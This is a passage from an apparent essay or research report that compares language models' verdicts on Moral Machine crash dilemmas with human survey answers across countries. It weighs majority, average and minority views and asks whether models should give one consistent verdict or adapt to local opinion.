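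The German rules are a useful second reference point, though they need not be the standard for a chatbot, which answers a hypothetical question and does not drive. A study could report how far a model's answers are from people's answers and from those of a rule-following model, so that readers can see which standard the model fails.

### The case for knowing public opinion

Awad and colleagues argue that a government that refuses to give children special protection must explain why, and must expect a backlash when a driverless car kills a child to save an adult. Knowing how strongly people feel helps it prepare for both. They do not claim that policymakers should obey the public. In *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the team calls the role of such data "modest yet valuable", as a way to tell policymakers more about their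 constituents' views.

Human scores can play the same role for language models. A developer can use a large distance from the human scores to see where users are likely to object, then decide whether to change the model or defend it. Claude models' preference for people of lower status and GPT-4o's slight preference for large characters need explaining, because equal treatment could justify indifference on these factors but not a reversal of the human preference.

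### Averages, majorities and minorities

An average can hide how opinion is divided. If 60 percent of a country's people save women in 45 percent of scenarios, and the other 40 percent save them in 70 percent, the average is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 70 = 55 percent, the same as the human rate for gender. Most people in this country lean slightly towards saving men, but the average shows a preference for women because the minority's preference is stronger.

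The released data include individual answers under anonymous codes, so researchers can look for such divisions. A single session contains only two scenarios about gender, which reveals very little about one person. The analysis would have to rely on visitors who played many sessions, and they may be unusual.

A model that always sides with the majority overrides everyone who disagrees, but matching the human rate does not really represent the minority's views either. On age, a model that matched the human rate would save the elderly in a quarter of cases, chosen more or less at random, while people who saved them may have had a reason, such as who was crossing on a red light.

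Reproducing the spread of human answers makes sense for a model that stands in for survey respondents. If a model makes decisions, few people would want it to save the smaller group one time in five because people chose that option in one answer out of five. Awad and colleagues hope for machines that, unlike humans, "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Such a machine would get a poor misalignment score because its answers would not vary as human answers do.

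### One verdict or many

Vida and colleagues point out drawbacks both to giving the same moral verdict in every language and to adapting to local opinion. If a uniform verdict mainly reflects the views in Western texts or those of a company, the model imposes them on everyone else. Rules from one country can also be unsuitable in another. Awad and colleagues note that people in poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers, and they doubt that the German principle of not sacrificing uninvolved people would suit every country.

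A model that adapts to local opinion also takes on local prejudice. Moral Machine visitors favoured people of higher status more strongly in more unequal countries, and favoured women less where women have worse prospects of health and survival. A model that followed these differences would give less protection to people who are already worse off. It would also give a bilingual user different answers about whose life to save, depending on the language of the question.

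The conflict is small for most crash dilemmas. All 130 countries on average favour larger groups, the young and people of higher status, so a model that picks the more popular side on these factors would give the same verdict everywhere. How strongly each country holds these preferences matters mainly when two of them favour different sides, as in a choice between one child and two pensioners. Footbridge is harder because approval of the push averages 51 percent and varies widely between countries, so a model that followed local majorities would approve of the push in some countries and condemn it in others.

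Current models' verdicts vary with the language but mostly do not match those of the people who speak it, so users get neither consistent answers nor local ones. Until that changes, the case for consistency is stronger, particularly on gender and status, where most people prefer equal treatment when it is an option. Someone who wants to know what people in Japan or Mexico think can still ask a consistent model to predict their answers.
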